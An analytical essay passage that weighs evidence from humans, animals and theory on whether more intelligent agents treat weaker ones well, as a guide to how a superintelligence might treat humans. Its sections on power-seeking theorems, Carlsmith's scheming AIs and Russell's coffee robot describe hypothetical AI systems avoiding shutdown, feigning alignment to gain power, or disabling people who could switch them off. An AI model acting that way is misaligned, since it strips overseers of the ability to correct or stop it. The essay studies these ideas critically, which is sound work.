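Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of good conduct is 70% judging by clever humans, 10% judging by dominant species and 40% judging by AI systems so far. Weighting the three equally gives 40%. Putting 60% of the weight on clever humans, 10% on dominant species and 30% on AI systems gives 55%. Swapping the weights of humans and dominant species gives 25%. Averaging avoids the extremes, but the result still depends heavily on the weights.

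Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has published his own weights for different "anchors", his word for reference classes that are broadly analogous to future AI systems (*Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, 2022). Current AI is the most obvious anchor, but it lacks abilities that appear only in larger systems. Steinhardt also uses humans as an anchor. In 2022 people were much better than AI at using tools such as search engines, learning from a single reading of a textbook and planning over months, so he expected sufficiently advanced systems to acquire these abilities too. AI systems now use search engines routinely, which suggests that humans were a helpful guide to what AI would be able to do, but they may not be a good guide to how it will behave.

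Steinhardt's third anchor is the thought experiment, particularly about what a perfect optimiser would do. This correctly suggests that a system trained to produce likely text has no built-in reason to be truthful, but it leaves out most of how neural networks learn. Steinhardt also suggests looking at animals, a broader class than humans, and at evolution and the economy, two powerful optimisation processes with no single mind in charge. He thinks people neglect complex systems, which include most of these other classes.

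In a follow-up post, *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current AI a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2. Everything else gets much less: evolution 0.5, the economy 0.4, humans 0.3, corporations and biological systems 0.2 each, and non-human animals 0.1. Humans and animals together have less than 4% of the total. He says many people give current AI at least five times the weight of thought experiments, or the reverse, and he thinks neither position is defensible. He puts animals last partly because they are hard to study and partly because he expects future systems to be more capable than humans.

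In the comments on the earlier post, Steinhardt explained why he gives humans so little weight. A reader had called the fear of comparing AI with humans a "mental blindspot", arguing that humans are nearly the only other things that think. Steinhardt replied that he does not much like humans as a reference class because it has "a single data point". He also thought our intuitions about people already affect how we imagine any intelligent agent, so we probably give humans too much weight without meaning to.

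Steinhardt is right to count humanity as a single data point if we are comparing different kinds of mind. If we want to know whether cleverer people are kinder, each person is a data point and we have plenty of data, but using them to predict an AI means assuming that a trend among humans also holds for a different kind of mind.

A commenter on the follow-up objected that weights make little sense without a specific question, because future AI will probably be like humans in some respects and unlike them in others. Steinhardt had already said that his weights would depend on the question. For the farmland question, complex systems probably deserve less than the weight of 3 he gave them, because knowing that large systems often surprise us doesn't help us predict whether the surprise will be pleasant.

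Another weakness of averaging is that someone has to decide what counts as one class. In the illustration above, equal weights gave 40%. If we replace "dominant species" with three separate classes, say humans, rats and ants, and each also gives 10%, equal weights over the five classes give 28%. The estimate falls by almost a third even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

### The space of all possible minds

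Some people try to avoid choosing among known minds by starting from all the minds that could exist. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured these minds much as Bostrom later did, with humanity as one tiny dot. The picture is a good warning against assuming an AI would be like a human, but it is much harder to turn into a prior. The obvious method is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to all cases we have no reason to treat differently. It would justify treating a superintelligence's goals as a random draw.

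The principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on how we count minds. Suppose four binary digits specify each design, so there are 16 designs. If the first digit is 0, the machine spares humans, whatever the other three digits are. If the first digit is 1, the machine harms humans in one of eight ways, depending on the other three. Treating all designs as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that the machine spares humans. But the eight harmless designs all behave identically, so there are only nine possible behaviours, and treating those as equally likely gives 1/9. If the last three digits instead gave the machine eight ways to look after humans and only one way to harm them, counting behaviours would give 8/9. The principle gives no reason to prefer one way of counting over another.

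Larger spaces have the same problem and a further one. *Artificial Fun* (2016) follows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in treating minds as algorithms, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. It infers that most possible minds are more intelligent than humans, since human minds can run only a limited number of algorithms. But a mind that no human could have may just as well be less intelligent. It is also not clear what "most" means in an endless list, because we can't give every mind the same probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, but their total would be zero if each were zero and infinite if each were any larger. We could give shorter programs more probability, but then we would no longer be indifferent between minds, and which programs are short depends on the programming language.

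A more careful version of the argument counts goals instead of minds. Alexander Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved a related theorem about an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. Roughly, if one action leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, then most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the action with more futures. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

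Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much this depends on how we divide up the states. In a simplified case, an agent will stay forever in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. If all rankings of the states are equally likely, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the agent likes shutdown best. Thorstad then replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states, one for each sheep, then 97 of the 100 states are in Dreamland, and the agent has a 97% chance of preferring to go there. Humans would be as safe from an agent in Dreamland as from one that had been shut down.

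A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then we could easily remove the danger by giving every AI a Dreamland. Or the defender could say that any sensible agent would see that the sheep are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it means giving up counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gets weaker results from a similar approach. Gallow imagines picking a superintelligence's desires at random and finds some bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards keeping its desires unchanged. Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that such a choice is more likely than it would be if all options were equally likely, so the bias could be quite small. Gallow also assumes that how much the agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it would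 like another. Critics find this unrealistic, since most agents that like one world would also like a world that is almost the same.

Even an agreed count of possible agents would not show what an actual agent will do. Thorstad describes an agent that gives a value of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to any other outcome. Most ways of reassigning these values among the outcomes would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, so it will shut itself down. The other assignments matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, which depends on how people built and trained it.

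Training usually relies on methods such as stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in many small steps to improve its performance on examples, so the resulting AI is not a random draw from all possible AIs. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its trainers' aims in order to gain power later. Carlsmith separates the claim that more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training from the conclusion that training will probably select a schemer. He calls the direct step from the claim to the conclusion the "strict counting argument", and he gives more weight to another version of the argument.

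Image recognition shows why the strict version is weak. Almost all the possible rules that label a thousand training photographs correctly would label new photographs more or less at random. Yet trained networks usually do well on new photographs, which we would not expect if we only counted rules. Training strongly favours some rules over others, and it may favour some goals over others too.

We cannot assume that training favours good minds, because it mainly affects the behaviour that it tests. Tigers are bright orange, which seems like poor camouflage, but their prey have trouble telling orange from green, so natural selection put little pressure on the colour. Similarly, a developer who rewards an AI for helpful answers may get helpful answers along with goals that the tests never revealed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows formally that two AIs with different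 internal models of the world can behave identically in every situation we have observed and then choose differently in a new one. In some cases an observer can still rule out certain decisions, and in the best case all but one. How much we can rule out for a superintelligence depends on what we can justifiably assume about its model of the world, which we cannot learn by counting possible minds.

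## What humans show about intelligence and conduct

Humans have left better records of intelligence and conduct than any other kind of agent, and some of the best are in Sweden. For decades, almost every young Swedish man took an intelligence test before military service, and personal identity numbers let researchers look up how the same men behaved many years later. The economists Elinder and Erixson (2025) did this for 1.2 million people in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*.

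Most of them were men born between 1951 and 1979, who took the test at 18 or 19. It covered logical, verbal and spatial ability and technical comprehension. High scores led to more attractive posts, so the men had a reason to try. Elinder and Erixson then used government registers to find out whether each man had given to charity between 2012 and 2015, voted in the 2009 election to the European Parliament, or lived in a household that owned an eco-friendly car between 2007 and 2015.

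Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports that men who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence, or about 15 IQ points, were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own an eco-friendly car. These are relative increases. Only about 17% of the men had a recorded donation, so a 40% increase raises the share to about 24%, and most men at the higher score still had no recorded donation.

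In a 2023 working paper, Elinder and Erixson break the results down by score. Men in the top group, with IQs above 126, were more than five times as likely to give as men in the bottom group, with IQs below 76, and more than twice as likely as men with average scores. Each step up the scale came with more giving, more voting and more eco-friendly cars. Scores on the logical and verbal parts of the test predicted all three behaviours best. Among the roughly 3,000 women who had volunteered for service and taken the test, a score one standard deviation higher went with 22% more giving and 16% more voting, but there was no clear link with eco-friendly cars.

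Clever men might behave well because they had generous parents or grew up in a good neighbourhood, rather than because of their own intelligence. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared twin brothers, who usually share both. The working paper has 5,890 pairs and adjusts for a personality assessment from the same military tests. A twin who scored one standard deviation higher than his brother was 26% more likely to give, 11% more likely to vote and 13% more likely to have an eco-friendly car. The published version has 5,786 pairs. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that this version still finds the links with giving and voting, but that the link with cars is no longer statistically significant. Family background seems to explain about half of the original association.

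Comparing twins does not completely rule out other explanations. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and quarter of birth, which does not separate identical twins from fraternal ones, so genes could explain some of the remaining link between intelligence and conduct. Whatever made one twin less intelligent than the other, such as an illness in infancy, might also have affected his conduct directly.

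### What the Swedish registers measure

Elinder and Erixson call these behaviours prosocial because they benefit other people or society, but do not claim that people do them solely, or even mainly, to help others. A man can vote because he enjoys politics or wants lower taxes, and a household might buy an electric car because it likes new technology. In the register, a vote for a cruel party also counts the same as a vote for a kind one.

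Charitable giving is the best measure of the three, since the giver loses money and somebody else gains it. But a man counted as a giver if he made a single gift of 200 kronor, about $20, in four years. The register leaves out coins in a collecting tin, volunteering, and care for a sick neighbour. Less clever men may do these things at least as often as clever men.

The donation records exist because Sweden briefly offered a tax reduction to people who gave at least 2,000 kronor in a year. Skill at finding tax breaks probably does not explain the link between intelligence and giving among men. Charities reported the gifts to the tax agency, so donors did not need to understand the tax code, and donations did not cluster at 2,000 kronor. Education explained part of the link in the published analysis, but income did not, even though clever men tend to earn more.

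Elinder and Erixson also had survey data in which 581 of the men rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. Men who scored one standard deviation higher in ability rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher on average. An earlier survey covering many countries had found a link of only 0.04, perhaps because it asked people to rate their own mathematical skill instead of testing it. Böckler and colleagues found that self-descriptions like these were almost unrelated to how much people gave away, so neither survey adds much evidence about whether more able people are more generous.

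The behaviours in the registers also require little sacrifice, and none of them involves power over a weaker party. A man who gives $20 to a hospital might still take his neighbour's land if nobody could stop him. The Swedish data are therefore good evidence that clever people do more of certain useful things, but only indirect evidence about the farmland question.

### Economic games

Laboratory games address that question more directly. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. In the public goods game, each player can keep money or pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best as a pair if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting, whatever the other does.

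Elinder and Erixson cite nine studies that related intelligence to behaviour in games of this kind. Four found that more intelligent players were less generous or cooperative, three found that they were more generous, and two found no link. In one of the four, Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine found that more intelligent people defected more often in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where players did not have to worry about revenge.

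Counting studies is a crude way to combine them, because it gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. Players may also treat the game as a puzzle about winning money, which clever players would solve better. Still, the dictator has complete power over the money and nothing to fear from the other player, much like the AI that could take farmland at no risk to itself. If intelligence reliably made people considerate in that position, we would expect these studies to agree more. The Swedish registers are much larger, but they record behaviour in ordinary life, where people have reputations and habits.

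### Violent crime

The link between intelligence and avoiding violent crime is much more consistent. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…?*, compared the enlistment scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 with their court convictions for violent crimes up to 2009. These crimes included assault, robbery, threats and homicide but not sexual offences.

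The test used a scale from 1 to 9, on which two points equal one standard deviation. Among the brothers whom Frisell and colleagues studied most closely, men with no violent conviction scored 5.2 on average, and men with at least one scored 3.8. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, although the paper's conclusion gives it as more than one. Conviction rates were lower at each higher score.

Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers with each other. In their statistical model, the coefficient for each extra point on the test is −0.19 in the ordinary comparison and −0.10 between full brothers. The overall rate of violent conviction among full brothers was 6.6%. For a man with that chance of conviction, a score one standard deviation higher would go with a chance of about 3% using the first coefficient and about 4.4% using the second.

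Errors in the test would somewhat weaken the link between scores and convictions when brothers are compared, even if upbringing had no effect. But Frisell and colleagues calculate that the test would have to be implausibly unreliable to explain the whole drop. The link weakened less among half-brothers who grew up together than among full brothers, and least among half-brothers who grew up apart. This pattern suggests that something brothers share at home affects both their scores and their chances of conviction.

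Convictions are an imperfect measure of violence. Frisell and colleagues think that less clever offenders are probably easier to identify and may do worse under interrogation, which would exaggerate the link between low intelligence and violence. Convictions also cover only illegal harm. An official who signs an order to clear a village does not appear in the crime register, and such officials are probably cleverer than average. Most violent criminals also take a serious risk of punishment for a small gain, so avoiding violent crime may show good sense as much as kindness.

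### Personality

Personality tests are meant to measure kindness more directly, mostly by asking people to describe themselves. Agreeableness, one of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use, includes compassion, politeness and cooperation. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, combined 375 samples totaling 329,621 people and found a correlation of −0.01 between agreeableness and general mental ability. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two measures have no linear relationship. The correlations for politeness, cooperation and lack of aggression were all 0.00.

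Compassion seemed to be an exception, with a correlation of 0.21 across 17 samples. But one of them, an American study called Project Talent, supplied about 99% of the people. Stanek and Ones leave it out in a second set of tables, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), and the correlation falls to −0.01. It is hard to say which figure is better. Project Talent was so large that chance can't explain its result, but a peculiarity in how it measured compassion could, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that. The other 16 samples used more varied methods but included only 3,021 people in total. An optimist who quotes the 0.21 should mention that it depends on a single study.

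Psychologists have also studied whether intelligence is related to the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, three traits that involve disregard for other people. Psychopaths lack remorse and empathy, Machiavellians manipulate others and have few firm moral standards, and narcissists feel superior and want to dominate. In *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, Michels combined 143 studies and found correlations with intelligence of −0.08 for psychopathy and 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism. Only the correlation with psychopathy was statistically significant. An earlier review of 48 samples, O'Boyle and colleagues' *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013), found no consistent link between intelligence and any of the three traits.

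The small link between intelligence and psychopathy comes from psychopathy's impulsive and criminal side. Charm, grandiosity and a tendency to manipulate people, which also count towards a psychopathy score, were unrelated to intelligence. Michels found a stronger correlation of −0.32 after pooling the raw data from seven studies, but those studies included only 966 people, compared with more than 34,000 in the main analysis.

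These results fit poorly with Sumner's view, which implies that psychopaths lack some part of full cognition. Intelligence tests show almost no deficit. With a correlation of −0.08, someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would have an expected IQ only about one point below average. The results also fit poorly with the idea that intelligence makes people ruthless, since the most intelligent people are not noticeably more manipulative than others.

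### Changes in the moral circle

Optimists also point out that humanity as a whole seems to have become more ethical as it learned more. In 1869 the historian W. E. H. Lecky described a circle of concern that expands from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer took up the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and argued that reason drives the expansion. People who justify their conduct to others in their group have to give reasons the others could accept, and "because it benefits me" is not one. Once they accept that their own interests count no more than those of other members, it is hard to explain why outsiders should count for less.

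Many historical changes support Singer's claim that reasoning leads people to widen their moral concern. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 even though it was profitable, and most countries now give women the vote. Many also have laws against cruelty to animals, although they still allow animals to be farmed. A superintelligence that reasoned better than humans might widen its moral concern further.

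But knowledge also helped people do terrible things to outsiders. The Atlantic slave trade depended on good ships and navigation, and it reached its height in the late eighteenth century, during the Enlightenment. In the 1830s the United States forced the Cherokee off their land in the south-east, much of it farmland, and thousands died. The Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, and they had won a case in the US Supreme Court. The government that removed them knew more than almost any government before it. The Cherokee removal is about as close as history comes to the farmland question.

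The historical trend's connection to intelligence is also unclear. Scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, but the campaign against slavery came earlier. The knowledge and power of whole societies grew throughout, along with wealth, trade and literacy. Since all of these increased together, one can't tell from the dates which of them led people to extend moral concern more widely.

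In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen questions whether the circle has widened at all. Gwern argues that people who describe moral progress count the beings that have entered the circle and forget those that have left. Gods and spirits once had claims on almost every part of life, and descendants tended their ancestors' graves and carried out the wishes of the dead. Most people in rich countries now ignore the gods of antiquity and think much less about what the dead wanted. Gwern says foetuses and prisoners have also lost some of their standing.

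One could reasonably reply that gods do not exist, so dropping them corrected a factual mistake and harmed no one. But if that change does not count as moral decline, then gains that came from correcting factual mistakes should not necessarily count as moral progress. C. S. Lewis remarked that people in England stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which shows better knowledge but not necessarily better morals. Some of the widening probably happened this way, for example when people gave up false beliefs about the abilities of women or of other races. The reply also fails for foetuses and prisoners, who certainly exist.

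McCluskey's worry that people judge the past by present standards also applies here. Someone who thinks abortion is murder will see a terrible narrowing of the moral circle where others see women gaining a right. Even so, Gwern's list does not show that the circle has shrunk overall. The abolition of slavery affected millions of people who could suffer, whereas a river god probably does not suffer from neglect.

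Gwern's argument matters for prediction mainly because it shows that a society can stop giving a group moral consideration after changing its beliefs about the facts. A superintelligence might do the same to humans if, for example, it kept the principle that all conscious beings matter but concluded that humans are not conscious in the way that counts. Humans would then be no safer than if it had abandoned the principle.

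### Education and moral improvement

Aaronson makes a related argument about education. He observes that anyone who accepts the practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement, and must see education as good in people who share their values and dangerous in everyone else. He rejects that version because he thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women.

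The argument is valid, but it depends on whether education improves people's goals. The Swedish data support this a little, since education explained part of the link between intelligence and good deeds. However, people who stay in school differ from those who leave. *Learning to give*, a study of people in Wisconsin and their siblings, found that those with a higher genetic propensity for schooling were more likely to donate blood and give to charity. The genes may work by keeping people in school longer, or they may affect generosity in some other way, so we can't assume that graduates give more because of what they learned.

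Aaronson himself raises the hard case of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who studied in Europe and later helped other countries towards nuclear weapons. Aaronson grants that the world would be better if Khan had never learned how to build them. Khan's education may not have made his goals worse, but it made them much more dangerous. A superintelligence's abilities would make bad goals far more dangerous still.

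Nazi Germany is a harder case. By 1933, Germany had won more Nobel Prizes in science than any other country. More than half of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates, mostly in law. Aaronson's answer that Nazi professors were mostly mediocre does not help much, because a mediocre professor is still far better educated than most people. If education improves goals, it should have had some effect on him.

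The officials at Wannsee had learned a great deal without questioning the aim of their work. This doesn't show that education makes people worse. Most educated people have never taken part in anything like the Holocaust, and Germany today has even more graduates and is much more humane than it was then.

### How large the human trend is

To compare the evidence on individuals, it helps to put it on one scale. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the correlation with ability is

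*r* = *b* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *b* is the rise in probability for each standard deviation of ability and *p* is the share of people who show the behaviour. For charitable giving in the Swedish working paper, *b* is 0.071 and *p* is about 0.17, so *r* is about 0.19. The table gives the same figure for the other measures, calculated from the published numbers where necessary.

| Measure | Correlation with intelligence |
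|---|---|
| Voting | 0.26 |
| Giving to charity | 0.19 |
| Self-rated altruism (Sweden) | 0.15 |
| Owning an eco-friendly car | 0.05 |
| Compassion | 0.21 with Project Talent, −0.01 without it |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 |
| Psychopathy | −0.08 |
| Conviction for a violent crime | −0.17 |

Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation associated with intelligence, which is about 7% for voting, 4% for giving, 3% for violent convictions, and close to zero for agreeableness and Machiavellianism. The table makes the link with violent convictions look weaker than it is in practice, because a correlation with something so rare can't be very high. None of these figures comes from comparing members of the same family. Among the Swedish twins, that comparison cut the link with giving by more than a third and the link with voting by more than half.

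Sumner is therefore right that more intelligent people tend to behave better, but the trend is modest and does not cover every kind of good conduct. Smarter people commit fewer violent crimes and do more of the good deeds that governments record. They do not seem to be more agreeable or less manipulative, and the evidence is mixed on whether they behave better in games where they can gain at someone else's expense.

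The trend also covers a limited range of ability. The Swedish test runs from IQs below 76 to IQs above 126, and the links with giving, voting and crime hold across that range. The test puts everyone above 126 in a single group, so it can't show whether a man with an IQ of 160 is any more generous than a man with an IQ of 130. There is much less evidence about people above that level. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* compared members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on intelligence tests, with three other groups. The members were not generally more or less agreeable, though in two of the three comparisons they were slightly more critical of other people. People who join Mensa may not be typical of those who qualify.

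## What animals show, and how humans treat them

Humans and mice differ far more in intelligence than an average person and a very clever one do, so comparing species may show whether conduct improves with intelligence. It may also show what happens when one species becomes far more capable than the others, although humans are the only clear example.

### Killing within a species

The broadest data are about killing. Gómez, Verdú and colleagues collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (2016). They calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species, counting every kind of killing from infanticide to war. Such killing occurred in almost 40% of the species but made up only about 0.3% of deaths on average.

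Primates, which include many of the cleverest mammals, had a much higher rate. Gómez and colleagues estimated from the mammal family tree that killings by their own species caused about 2.3% of deaths around the time primates first appeared. But whales, which also have large brains, rarely kill each other, and the same is true of bats and rabbits. At the other extreme, according to Live Science's *Do Animals Murder Each Other?*, about 20% of meerkats are killed by other meerkats. The study's lead researcher told Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence* that he also found high levels among rhinos, marmots and horses. This list shows no clear trend with intelligence in either direction.

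Gómez and colleagues found that killing was more common in species that live in groups and in species that defend territories, though they did not test the effect of intelligence. Humans do both, and they predicted from our place in the family tree that other people would cause about 2% of human deaths. The prehistoric evidence roughly matches this figure, although many fatal wounds leave no mark on a skeleton. The rate was higher in most later periods and then fell sharply in modern times. Chiefdoms were more violent than predicted, and states were less violent. Human brains hardly changed over these few thousand years, so people with much the same natural abilities killed at very different rates depending on their kind of society.

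A single rate of killing also mixes very different acts. Most killings among mammals are of infants, as Live Science points out, and humans, wolves, lions and spotted hyenas are among the few species that routinely kill adults. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, therefore looked at each kind of aggression separately in 100 primate species. They found evidence of infanticide in 65%, of adults killing adults from other groups in 22%, and of adults killing adults within their own group in 19%. Species with one kind of killing were more likely to have the others, but how often a species squabbled poorly predicted whether it killed.

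Majolo and colleagues suggest that killing adults is rarer partly because it takes more thought. The attackers have to cooperate, and it helps if they can plan an ambush and make sure they outnumber the victim. If so, intelligence makes killing adults easier, whether or not it makes animals want to do it. The motives seem largely reproductive. Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías found in *Killing conspecific adults in mammals* (2021) that males kill adults more often in species where the sexes differ in size and males have weapons for fighting each other. Killing of adults by females is associated with infanticide, probably because mothers are defending their young.

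### Brain size, quarrels and self-control

Some studies compare behavior with brain size directly. Cowl and Shultz, in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, used records of conflict between females in 45 wild populations from 23 species. Conflicts ranged from attacks to one female giving up her place to another. Females in larger-brained species had more conflicts in total, but not more with any one companion. Large-brained primates tend to live in large groups, where each female has more companions to quarrel with.

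Cowl and Shultz also expected less conflict in species known for cooperative behaviour, such as forming coalitions or breaking up other animals' fights, but found no relationship. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014) compared 86 groups from 38 species and found no link between cognitive ability and how often males team up against others. So among primates, a bigger brain does not seem to bring more teamwork or more hostility towards a given companion.

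Self-control looks more promising for an optimist, since an animal that grabs whatever it sees can hardly share. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes two tasks that Evan MacLean and colleagues used in 2014 to test it in 567 animals from 36 species. In one, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. In the other, the experimenters hid food in the same place several times and then moved it while the animal watched. Species with larger brains did better, but the size of a species' social groups did not strongly predict performance.

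Later studies complicated this result. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match great apes despite their much smaller brains. A re-analysis of MacLean's data, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance when the food moved. There is also some doubt about what the tasks measure. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a useless movement, which is all the cylinder requires, from giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later.

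The main problem with using these self-control tasks to predict how an agent treats others is that no other animal gains or loses anything in them. The animal that holds back gets the food. Chimpanzees also use self-control when they go unusually quiet on patrol near a neighbouring group, and on some of these patrols they kill a neighbour.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos offer a more controlled comparison, because their common ancestor lived only about two million years ago. The Congo River now separates them. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann and colleagues gave both species 16 tasks. According to *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan*, bonobos did better at tasks about what others see and think, and chimpanzees did better at tasks about tools and physical causes. Neither species is clearly more intelligent, yet chimpanzees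 have a reputation for war and bonobos for peace, which seems to show that similar minds can behave very differently.

Chimpanzees and bonobos differ less in everyday aggression than their reputations suggest. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) observed 189 apes in 22 zoo groups. They found no overall difference between the species, even when they counted only physical attacks. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Female bonobos were more aggressive toward males than female chimpanzees were. Studies of wild apes have produced conflicting results. One found more physical aggression among male chimpanzees, and another found that male bonobos at one site were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania.

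Chimpanzees sometimes kill their neighbours, and occasionally adults or infants in their own group. The first recorded death of an infant after bonobos attacked a female from another group came only in August 2024. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mostly female band attacked a mother called Rose. Soon afterwards, a young female from the attackers' group was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter. An adolescent male handled the infant roughly and dropped her. His mother then carried her for a day and held her to the nipple, but the infant died. Gareta García and colleagues think her death was a by-product of the attack, not its aim.

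Zoo groups do not meet rival groups, so Bryon and colleagues could not have observed violence between groups. Bonobos may well quarrel as much as chimpanzees but kill far less, which would fit the weak link between quarreling and killing in other primates.

The usual explanation for the difference starts with food, which is more plentiful and more evenly spread where bonobos live. Bonobos also do not have to compete with gorillas for it. Females can therefore stay together and join forces against aggressive males. This is only one pair of species, and nobody can rerun their evolution to check the explanation. But if it is right, competition and the balance of power within the group, much more than intelligence, made chimpanzees more lethal than bonobos.

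### The drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors, who lived in groups where a clever ape could rise in rank and leave more offspring. But intelligence can help an animal dominate others without making it want to. An AI would not have gone through this social evolution, so they conclude that it would have no wish to dominate unless somebody gave it one.

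The animal evidence mostly supports them. Killing is more common in species that live in groups and defend territories, and two ape species of similar ability kill at very different rates. None of the studies above suggests that a species becomes more domineering just because it becomes cleverer.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that an AI might seek power without a drive to dominate. A robot that wants only to fetch coffee, and feels no resentment or interest in rank, is still more likely to succeed if it disables a person who might switch it off on the way. LeCun answered that designers would build in safeguards and correct mistakes as they appeared. He may be right, but his answer depends on what engineers do, and it gives up the idea that an AI would be safe simply because it lacked a drive to dominate.

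Most studies of animal aggression can't test Russell's reply, because they cover animals that compete with their own kind for mates and rank. Violence between species is a better test. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two attacks in Gabon in which chimpanzees greatly outnumbered gorillas and killed an infant. The chimpanzees were most likely hunting the gorillas or removing competitors for food. Neither explanation requires that they wanted to outrank the gorillas. Humans provide far more evidence, because we have affected almost every other large land animal.

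### What humans did to weaker species

Most of the world's large land animals disappeared after humans arrived. Australia lost nearly nine in ten of its genera of large mammals, South America about eight in ten and North America about seven in ten. People who use extinctions as a base rate for AI catastrophe usually have these losses in mind. The climate was also changing in some of these places, particularly in the Americas at the end of the last ice age, and researchers still argue about how much each cause contributed. Climate change is harder to blame in New Zealand. Moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms, had lived there for millions of years and died out within about two centuries of first human settlement.

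Africa lost fewer than two in ten of its genera of large animals. A common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans and grew wary as human hunters slowly improved. The first humans that moa met were already skilled hunters. If this explanation is correct, how fast a gap in ability opens matters as well as how large it is, so humans would be at greater risk if AI passed them quickly.

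The animals that did best in numbers were those that humans wanted to eat or milk. Livestock now make up about 60% of the mass of all mammals, and humans make up most of the rest. Wild mammals, from mice to whales, account for about 5%. An evolutionary biologist might call cattle a great success because there are so many of them, but few people would want a superintelligence to keep humans as we keep cattle.

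Hardly any of this harm came from a drive to dominate. The hunters wanted meat, and a farmer who drains a marsh isn't trying to dominate the frogs. Russell described this pattern. It shows that Zador and LeCun's argument, even if entirely right about apes, covers only one of the ways a powerful agent can harm a weaker one.

### Protected species, pets and chickens

People also try to protect animals. Most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, and humpback whales have since recovered in many seas. But petroleum and vegetable oils had already replaced whale oil by then, so the ban cost most countries little. India's protection of wild elephants is a stronger reason for optimism, because elephants kill about 500 people there a year. However, the people at risk are mainly poor villagers, who had little say in the policy.

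Humans farm almost half of the world's habitable land and have mostly left other species the land they did not want. They have set aside large areas for nature, but these tend to be high, steep, dry or remote places where farming would not pay.

Pets do much better than most animals. The world has hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves, and many owners would spend a month's wages to save a sick dog. But owners also control nearly everything about a dog's life, including where it goes and whether it breeds, and breeders have given pugs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. We also chose these species and then bred them to please us. A superintelligence might not be fond of humans, or might prefer an altered version of us.

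McCluskey suggests in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* that how humans treat cats and chickens is a useful analogy for how very different minds might treat each other. His impression is that greater intelligence has not made humans treat these animals more ethically, though greater wealth has helped slightly. He says most people already know the moral objections to factory farming but respond mainly to the price of chicken. More generally, he thinks the moral circle has grown largely because people weighed practical advantages and disadvantages, and that principled altruism helped only modestly.

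This is only an impression, but it fits what people do. The European Union was far richer than most of the world when its ban on the barest cages for hens took effect in 2012, yet most of the chickens that Europeans eat still grow up in crowded sheds. People also eat more meat as they get richer, so a rich country may treat each chicken a little better and still raise many more of them in bad conditions.

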